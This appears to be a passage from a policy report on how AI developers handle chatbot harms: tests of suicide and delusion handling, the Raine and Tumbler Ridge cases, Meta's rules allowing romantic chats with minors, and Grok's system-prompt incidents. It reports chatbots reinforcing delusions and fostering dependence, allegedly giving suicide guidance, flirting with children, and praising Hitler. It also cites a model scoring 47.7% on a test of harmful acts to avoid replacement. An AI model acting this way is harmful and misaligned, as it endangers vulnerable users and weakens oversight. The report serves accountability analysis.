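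Developers have begun to test longer conversations themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, while the October version remained more stable. Anthropic published multi-turn results in December, apparently from conversations of 15 turns, but gave only overall scores. An overall score of 90% could mean that a model behaves well 90% of the time throughout a conversation, or that it starts at 100% and ends at 80%, which would be much worse for the heaviest users.

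Morrin prefers tests that follow the whole course of a conversation. One such test, Psychosis-bench, uses 12-turn scenarios, and a second AI model judges whether each reply challenges the delusion, keeps it going or amplifies it. Another, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, to make 30 scenarios of up to ten turns. Conversations in both tests are short compared with real spirals, which can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

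In the City University of New York test that put GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro in its high-risk group, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on and the simulated user grew more delusional. Luke Nicholls, who ran the test, told the *Observer* that the extra context helped these models recognise a person in crisis. Developers can therefore reduce the tendency of models to become less safe in long conversations, although a simulated user who becomes steadily more disturbed may be easier to recognise than a real one whose condition changes from day to day.

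The company mpathic, started by clinical psychologists, found that leading models were generally good at spotting direct threats of suicide but less reliable when users hinted at hopelessness or talked about dieting in the language of wellness. In its conversations about misinformation across six major models, the most common fault was reinforcing the user's belief without enough scrutiny.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Where it detected a risk that Ash's own warning software had missed, psychologists could review the conversation. They found three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent in which the user had received no crisis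 resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. Those three were 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged, which implies a total of about 790.

These numbers are much better than Ash's results on published test questions, and the paper concludes that developers should monitor real use continuously. But four of its six authors work for the company that makes Ash. The researchers also ran the test questions without Ash's separate warning software, which was active in the real conversations, so part of the improvement may come from that software rather than from easier conversations. The bigger limitation for the psychologist is that the study counted a failure only when a user at risk received no crisis resources. If Ash had slowly made someone dependent on it, without any mention of self-harm, the study would have counted the conversation as safe.

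GPT-5, a general chatbot, gave direct answers to suicide-related questions 54% of the time, compared with 11% for Ash. Some of those answers may have been appropriate, since the questions included a request for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts, which many people would want a chatbot to answer. GPT-5 never directly answered the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous.

A transcript can't show what happens to a user after the conversation ends. One man in the *Observer* investigation, Jim, became convinced that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. He stopped sleeping and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and his doctors took months to connect his illness to the chatbot. Morrin wants researchers to ask users how certain they feel and whether they would still consider contrary evidence,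 and to find out how they slept that night. He also proposes that clinicians collect suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link transcripts to health records. This could eventually give the psychologist an estimate of how many people a chatbot harms, which the worked example of a billion users lacked.

### What chatbots do when someone is suicidal

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with 145 partner organisations, held a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for this workshop, and compared what the main developers had published by February.

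| Developer | Published approach to suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier brings up a crisis banner, and automated audits check whether Claude agrees with hopeless thoughts |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT responds with empathy, may suggest calming exercises, and directs the user to professional help |
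| Meta | Outside developers can use a safety model, Llama Guard, to block harmful responses |
| xAI | The usage policy forbids promoting self-harm; Grok reportedly offers crisis resources inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | The terms of use don't mention the subject |

The main disagreement is over whether the chatbot should keep talking. Google's approach avoids the risk that the model says something worse later in the conversation, a concern that evidence on long conversations somewhat supports. But clinicians warn against abandoning a person in crisis. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room, and cites crisis-line research in which people often improved while someone stayed with them. He acknowledges that this research doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, because it concerns conversations between people.

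Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which the person already helping a patient puts them directly in touch with someone who can do more. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no developer that arranged such handoffs for suicidal users or reported them to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

There are good reasons for that restraint. Even trained clinicians predict suicide poorly. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it anything. And a police visit can be dangerous. After a fight with Taylor, his father called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Officers shot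 Taylor when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters, so a user's attachment to a chatbot is close to what the company sells. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. The company denied the claims, and the suit was still pending in December 2025, according to PolitiFact. By April 2026, Character.AI had settled suits by several families who alleged harm to minors, though the settlements don't establish whether the chatbots caused the harm. The company said it had invested "tremendous effort and resources in safety".

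Character Technologies is not among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks METR counted. If frameworks were the main reason companies neglected emotional dependence, a company without one should have given it more attention. Garcia's allegations do not suggest that Character Technologies did, but one company is weak evidence, especially when its business depends on companionship.

Without a framework, there is also no published account, like OpenAI's, of who reviews a risk and who makes the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell who at Character Technologies was responsible for the risk of emotional dependence when Garcia's son was using the app, or whether that person could have held back a feature. Anyone with that job would have had difficulty arguing for less absorbing characters, because they would also have made the product less successful.

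### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. He had sent it more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to Morrin. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son instructions for a method of suicide and offered to help him write a suicide note, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market.

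*Teen killed himself after ‘months of encouragement from ChatGPT’, lawsuit claims* reports that after the family sued, OpenAI admitted its systems could "fall short" and promised stronger protections for users under 18. In court, however, it argues that Raine broke its terms of service and that the complaint quotes selectively from conversations that need more context. That context could matter a great deal, since a few terrible replies among thousands might give a misleading picture of how ChatGPT usually treated him. But the argument about the terms of service doesn't address the criticism of the safeguards, which are supposed to protect people like a suicidal 16-year-old who breaks the rules.

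Before Raine's death, some OpenAI staff had responsibility for handling parts of the problem. The company already tested some answers about suicide before it released a model. Its safety researchers had also worked with MIT on a study of heavy users, which produced troubling findings and appeared online in March 2025. The study led to the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had suffered.

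The colleagues' objection may have been correct, but it would be a better reason to reject a difficult change than an easy one. OpenAI could have tried a break reminder on some users and dropped it if it annoyed them or did no good. A reminder might not have helped Raine. But the researchers had evidence and a proposal, and no rule required the product team to act on them or explain why it wouldn't.

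The tests on suicide could affect whether OpenAI released a model, but OpenAI couldn't use them to intervene in a conversation months later. Its investigators did look at conversations, though not yet for psychological distress, so neither the testers nor the investigators were watching for conversations like Raine's.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI employees flagged the account, and about a dozen of them discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to *The Standard*. OpenAI gave the police information about her only after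 the attack.

Summaries of the *Journal*'s report differ on who decided not to alert the authorities. Fortune (2026) writes that the group of employees did. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, and The Standard adds that some employees had urged leaders to alert the authorities. If the employees decided, they had real power and misjudged the danger. If the leaders decided, the employees could take concerns to them and ban an account, but lacked the authority to contact the police. Two of the three summaries support the second version, though all three depend on the *Journal*'s report.

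OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to law enforcement if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to 1News (2026). The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. It may have applied the imminence requirement correctly, because the attack came about eight months later. But a threat can be credible long before it is imminent, so a rule that requires both will miss someone who thinks about violence for most of a year.

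With biological weapons, by contrast, OpenAI acts without evidence that anyone is about to attack. But a false alarm about a model wastes some of OpenAI's time and money, while a false alarm about a user may send the police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, and each week one in a million, or 800 people, writes something violent enough to alarm a reviewer. If two of them will go on to hurt someone, a company that refers all 800 to the police will report 399 harmless people for every dangerous one. This is a strong argument against automatic referral, but a weaker one against referring Van Rootselaar, because employees had already read her messages and some thought the messages indicated real violence. The police might also have known things about her that OpenAI didn't. Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented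 the attack, and it is easier to see which account mattered now than it was in June 2025.

The ban could do little to protect her potential victims. She didn't need ChatGPT to carry out a shooting, and OpenAI could learn nothing more from an account she could no longer use. OpenAI's frameworks wouldn't have helped the employees either, because eight deaths are far below the threshold in both frameworks, and the danger came from a person OpenAI knew about rather than from a new ability of its model.

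Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for failing to alert the police. According to Particle's *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, victims' families have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, which says it has strengthened its referral rules. The summary also mentions other violent conversations that staff urged OpenAI to report to the police, which leaders did not always do. If that is right, Tumbler Ridge was not an isolated disagreement, and the new rules may not be enough unless they also specify who can make a referral.

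### Later lawsuits and OpenAI's changes

More plaintiffs sued OpenAI in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three suits on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the conversations turned to philosophy without his asking and persuaded him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. The lawyers expect all three suits to join a proceeding in San Francisco that coordinates cases against OpenAI. ČT24's *Zaměstnance OpenAI obvinili z pokusu odposlouchávat vedení* reports that eight US states also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encourages children to harm themselves or others.

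On 27 October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT had helped their daughter reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors before she died. Mint (2026) reports that Wan had exchanged more than 270,000 messages with the chatbot and expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called her death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Her parents also allege that OpenAI enforced its limits on reproducing copyrighted text more rigorously than its limits on medical advice. If they can prove this, it would be evidence that the company was able to enforce its limits on medical advice but gave them lower priority.

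By then OpenAI had added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests and had begun, in September 2025, to move sensitive conversations to models that handle them with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quotes that the system chooses the model separately for each message. That should help when a user mentions suicide, but it may help less with someone like Brooks, whose messages about mathematics may not have looked sensitive.

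In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an option between doing nothing and calling the police. A user names a friend or relative in advance. According to *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, if software detects possible talk of self-harm, trained employees read the conversation, and if they consider it serious, they send the contact a short message that doesn't reveal what the user wrote. The employees can bring in another person while the conversation is still going on, which nobody seems to have done in Raine's case. But the feature protects only users who have named a contact, and someone who has withdrawn from everyone may have nobody to name.

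OpenAI also appointed eight outside experts to a council on well-being and AI. One member told the *Observer* that the council talks to employees who already recognise these problems and doesn't know where the rest of the company stands. Members also didn't know how OpenAI had estimated that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The council can advise, but its members have less access to internal records than OpenAI employees, who can ask for a summary of the biological tests.

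For minors, OpenAI added parental controls and then, in August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens. This mode starts automatically when a user is known or suspected to be under 18. It has more content safeguards, can notify parents, and limits how human the chatbot may pretend to be. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcome a separate experience for minors but want evidence that the protections work. The protections depend largely on whether the system can recognise teenagers, who can lie about their age. The mode might have covered Raine, who was 16, but not Wan, Brooks or Taylor, who were adults.

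## Meta's chatbot rules for minors

OpenAI's psychologist has no rule that could hold back a release. Meta had both a written rule on how its chatbots could talk to children and staff responsible for child safety. But in August 2025, Reuters reported that the rule allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

### What the standards allowed

The rule came from an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

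The standards let a chatbot flirt with a child, join in romantic role play and praise the child's looks, but barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Senator Markey pointed out in a letter to Meta that the examples repeatedly involved children, whom the company claims to keep off its platforms.

According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." The caveat is reasonable in a manual for contractors, who must judge many replies and can't reject every clumsy one. But a list of acceptable replies sets a minimum standard, and any such standard should rule out romantic replies to children.

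Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and said that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta left other passages that Reuters had raised unchanged. It would not comment on an exception to its ban on hate speech, under which a chatbot could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It also declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not check the changes.

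### The objections inside Meta

Meta staff had objected to romantic chatbots more than a year earlier. Their messages became public in January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accuses the company of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions on Facebook and Instagram. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes several of the messages.

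In January 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. He did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. In February, an employee said that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wanted to block it, along with explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a meeting that month, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed".

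In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to the same exchange, colleagues were working on romance chatbots for users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the company's approach was unwise and worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation.

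The state selected these messages to support its case, and Stone accused it of cherry-picking. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the filing cites, so his views come from other people's accounts. Stone also argues that even these documents show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. That is true, but a chatbot can play a 14-year-old's boyfriend without using explicit language. The standards that Reuters later found had a similar limit, permitting romance but forbidding some of the more sexual language. This similarity makes it harder to believe that the passage was only a drafting error, although the published messages don't show who wrote it or when.

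The child safety staff had enough standing for their concerns to reach the chief executive, who seems to have agreed with them about adults and underage characters. They lost the argument over parental controls. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, so even the point the staff apparently won did not hold in practice.

### Why Meta's framework did not apply

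Meta did not publish a safety framework until February 2025, so nobody in the dispute of early 2024 could have appealed to it, and it can't explain why Meta released the chatbots. But the framework had been in force for six months by the time Reuters saw the standards, and nothing in it had led anyone to correct them.

The first version, which Meta (2025) called the Frontier AI Framework, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI drew some of its own criteria from it. Under the framework, Meta first compared a planned model with similar ones and held workshops with experts to imagine how the model might contribute to a catastrophe. It then tested the model and added safeguards. Finally, a leadership team approved the release or asked for more tests or safeguards. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, development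 had to stop. If a model gave significant help towards such a scenario, Meta could not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

A reviewer would have struggled to use this process against the romantic chatbots. The framework applied to forthcoming models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so it did not cover a new character or content rule. If the chatbots were due to run on such a model, the reviewer would still have had to link them to a catastrophic outcome, and the listed outcomes all involved hacking or chemical and biological weapons. A workshop could add an outcome, but only if it met criteria much like OpenAI's, and sexualised chat with minors would probably have failed the severity criterion. The tests checked whether a model would help an attacker, and there was no attacker in this case, so a model that flirted with every child who used it could have been placed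 in the lowest risk band.

Like OpenAI, Meta left harms outside its framework's catastrophic-risk categories to other processes. It did not want to spread its efforts over many "theoretical risks", but the romantic chatbots were already in use, and its child safety staff had objected to them.

In the April 2026 version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta added loss of control as a third area and marked nuclear risks, radiological risks and AI that operates physical machines for further research. It did not add child safety. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the first model released under the new version, covers content safety in a separate part and describes it as outside the framework's catastrophic risks. In July, Meta (2026) assessed the next model, Muse Spark 1.1, against the same three areas.

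The new framework gives staff more power over the risks it covers. It puts the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of release decisions. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report problems confidentially or anonymously, learn the outcome, and be protected from retaliation. The procedure covers breaches of the framework and dangers to the public from catastrophic risk, so someone with Sinha's objection would have to use the company's general complaints policy. Meta also requires a risk review for new launches across the company, which could well include chatbots for teenagers. But a reviewer applying the standards of early August 2025 would have found that they allowed romance with a child.

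### A bad rule with an owner

Adding sexualised chat with minors to the framework would not have solved this problem. Suppose Meta had done so early in 2025, with a responsible executive, a compulsory test and the power to block a launch. A tester holds 1,000 conversations in which the user claims to be 14, and the chatbot joins in a romance in 300 of them. If the tester judges the replies by the content standards, and the romance stays within their limits, the tester finds no violations and the launch goes ahead. Once Meta has removed the passage and banned such conversations, the tester would count 300 failures in the same transcripts.

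In Meta's published tests of Muse Spark, the company's content safety policy defines what counts as a violation. In one test, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got the model to violate the policy 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are useful for judging how well the models resist pressure, but they can't be used to find mistakes in the policy. Testers need a fixed definition of failure, so someone else has to check it for mistakes.

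The way Meta trains its newer models could make a bad rule either more harmful or easier to notice. Meta said in April 2026 that it had turned its trust and safety guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind them. It expects the model to handle unforeseen situations better. However, such a model may apply a wrong guideline more widely than one that has learned only a list of cases. Having to write down a reason for each principle could also help expose a bad rule, since it is hard to think of a convincing reason to let a chatbot engage a child romantically.

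Risks inside a framework can have weak standards too, even when they have an owner and a test. For loss of control, Meta's new framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model behaves harmfully in staged situations, for instance to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, which would have exceeded a limit of 40%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The 50% limit applies only to models above a certain level of ability, and Meta may revise it.

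A missing owner and a bad standard are separate failures. It would help the psychologist at OpenAI a great deal if the company made someone responsible for her problem and required a test. At Meta, Sinha was already responsible for child safety, but the company approved a rule that allowed what he might have been expected to prevent. When the rule is the problem, staff need a way to challenge it, preferably by appealing to people who did not approve it. A wider framework might have provided this indirectly, because Meta invites outside experts to some of its workshops and one of them might have asked to see the standards.

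The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, and 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company about it in May, according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*. Those complaints were about the chatbots' behavior, and the passages were still in Meta's standards in August. Meta removed them within weeks of Reuters asking about the text. This is only one case, but it suggests that outsiders can get a bad rule corrected much faster if they can read it.

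Meta has since promised to publish a model spec, like OpenAI's, and to report how well each frontier model follows it. Planned topics include honesty, refusals and reasonable care. A general commitment to reasonable care would not necessarily have exposed the problems with the old standards, because those problems were in the detailed examples.

### Investigations, lawsuits and changes for teenagers

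Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry soon after the Reuters report. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. He gave Meta until 19 September 2025 to produce every draft and final version, its enforcement instructions, and a list of known gaps. The drafts could show whether anyone objected to the passage before it was approved, but it is unclear what Meta handed over.

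Attorneys general from 42 states and two territories wrote to Meta and 12 other AI companies the same month. They argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a human is not excused when a machine does it. The Federal Trade Commission later began an inquiry into companion chatbots.

Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that the court in the New Mexico case ordered Meta in August 2026 to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. The suit covers much more than chatbots, so the amount can't be attributed to the content standards alone.

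The same caution applies to a much larger settlement that month. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to end a suit over the design of Facebook and Instagram, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Tech Policy Press counts 52 attorneys general in the agreement and notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The states filed their complaint in October 2023 (PPC Land, 2026), before the companion chatbots came out. The changes NPR describes include time limits and a night-time block for users under 18. Meta must also accept an independent auditor who has broad access to information and may speak directly to the attorneys general. Such an auditor would have been useful to the child safety staff of 2024 if the auditor's remit had covered chatbots.

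In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's chats with AI characters, block particular characters and learn what the conversations were about without reading them, according to Fortune (2025). Staff had asked for similar controls 19 months earlier. In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters altogether until it had a new version ready, as Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta* (2026) reports.

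The January restriction on AI characters covers users who give a teenager's date of birth and those Meta's software classifies as minors. They can still use the main assistant, according to Digital Watch's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. The content standards applied to both the assistant and the characters, so teenagers who use the assistant still depend on the revised rules that Meta declined to show Reuters.

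## Grok's outputs after changes to its instructions

Meta used more than 200 pages of standards to shape how its chatbots talked, but a company can also change a chatbot's conduct by editing a single sentence. In 2025 such edits repeatedly went wrong at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. People can talk to Grok privately or tag it on Musk's social network X, where it replies publicly.

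### How a few lines change a chatbot

The company's software adds the system prompt to each user message and passes the combined text to the model. If an engineer saves a new system prompt, the next reply can follow it without any change to the model. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such a change can alter behaviour quickly without a full update.

A framework that mainly reviews new or more capable models, as OpenAI's does, has nothing to assess when only a model's instructions change. The psychologist could spend a week testing a model, and a colleague could then rewrite its instructions the day after release.

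The *New York Times* measured the effect of the changes by asking Grok the same questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

### The unauthorised change in May

xAI had a warning in February 2025, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and several of them spotted the line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said that xAI had reverted the change immediately and that the system was working as it should, Fortune (2025) reported. But the check that worked was users reading the prompt after it had gone live.

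At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so even when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of HBO's streaming service.

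Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Grok's own explanations did not clarify the cause. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no.

xAI admitted that the person had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The statement was vague about the culprit, VentureBeat noted, so outsiders can't tell whether this was an engineer with routine access or someone more senior. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

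### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced an improved Grok, according to PolitiFact. Within days xAI had instructed it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It later blamed other lines in the instructions for Grok's behavior.

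Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot on X, and the update unexpectedly brought back instructions the company had retired. Staff looked for the instructions responsible by running experiments, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. They identified three lines: that Grok should tell it like it is and not fear offending politically correct people; that it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

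These lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI noticed the replies that morning, so the bot kept running for at least three more hours. xAI then froze Grok's account on X, but users could still talk to it privately, according to KION. Presumably the retired instructions had affected only the bot on X.

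xAI said that it had deleted the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt. It had already promised to publish its prompts in May, but Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Outsiders could therefore read the milder line about political incorrectness but not the one that xAI blamed.

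KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk, however, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model (Maginative, 2025). Both may be partly right. The update explains why the behaviour began that night, but the same three lines might have made a differently trained model rude without making it praise Hitler.

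When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Despite Musk's earlier complaint, xAI fixed these faults by changing the instructions, and this time it published the edit, according to Willison (2025).

### What xAI's framework covered

No finished xAI framework was in force during either episode. The draft that xAI (2025) published in February was meant for future models "not currently in development", which excluded every version of Grok then available. Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI promised an update within three months and missed its deadline of 10 May. The "white genocide" replies began four days after that deadline.

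xAI (2025) completed the first final version on 20 August, six weeks after the antisemitic posts. xAI (2025) revised it on 30 December to comply with California's law, and xAI (2026) issued another version that took effect on 30 June.

| Version | Risks covered | Closest it comes to hateful output | Role of system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use and loss of control | AI values that conflict with humanity's interests | None |
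| August 2025 | The same two | A test for sycophancy | A safeguard that supports refusals and honesty |
| December 2025 | The same two, including California's definition of catastrophic risk | The same test | The same safeguard |
| June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Harm to "fundamental rights" | A safeguard that supports refusals |

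No version of xAI's framework includes hateful output as a category, and a hateful post would fall far short of xAI's severity figures, which began at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harmful manipulation category, added in 2026, covers people who misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. Hate speech can violate fundamental rights, but xAI mentions these rights only as something that harm from its four main risks might affect. xAI can also assess other risks if it chooses.

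The July instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, which is much like sycophancy. xAI tests for sycophancy because it thinks the tendency could make loss of control more likely, whereas OpenAI's framework has no such test. But among tendencies of this kind, xAI's 2025 framework sets a limit only for dishonesty. The limit is lenient, requiring only that a model under pressure lie in fewer than half of the cases on a standard test. In August xAI also wrote that its models did not show high levels of such tendencies in real-world use.

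The 2025 versions of xAI's framework also didn't require a new test when someone changed Grok's instructions. METR's comparison lists nine developers whose policies specify when or how often to evaluate models, and xAI is not among them. The 2026 version lists occasions for smaller evaluations, such as an updated model, a serious incident or an integration that materially increases risk. A new system prompt isn't on the list, and xAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations.

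This omission is odd even for a company concerned only with catastrophes, because xAI uses the system prompt to help Grok refuse dangerous requests. A careless edit could make Grok more likely to help with weapons, as well as to produce offensive text.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and by the end of the month users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images.

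Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. With a team that small, a focus on catastrophic risk evidently does not explain why xAI neglected these images.

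Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that X's safety team had little or no oversight of Grok's posts, and that Musk complained at a meeting about restrictions on the image generator. Around that time, three people who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Most of these sources are anonymous, and xAI did not answer the reporters' questions, but the accounts agree with one another.

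xAI's usage policy already banned the sexualisation of children. On 14 January 2026 the company announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. California, Britain and the European Commission opened investigations. An EU ban on tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce those it had.

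### A risk category or change control

The company faces a similar choice between two remedies. It could add hateful output to the framework as a tracked category, with an owner, a test and a limit. Or it could use change control, an ordinary practice in software engineering. Under change control, a second person reviews every change to the instructions, the company tests the result before it goes live, and a log records the text, author, reviewer and time.

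Adding a category for this kind of harm to xAI's framework would probably not have prevented the May incident. If xAI ran the test before releasing each model, nobody would have had a reason to run it the night the instructions changed, and someone who evades one review can evade another. Change control would have worked better if the software blocked any prompt that lacked a second person's approval. xAI already required a review, so a rule alone would not have been enough. An administrator might still be able to override the block, so xAI would also need an alarm that goes off whenever the live instructions differ from the last approved text.

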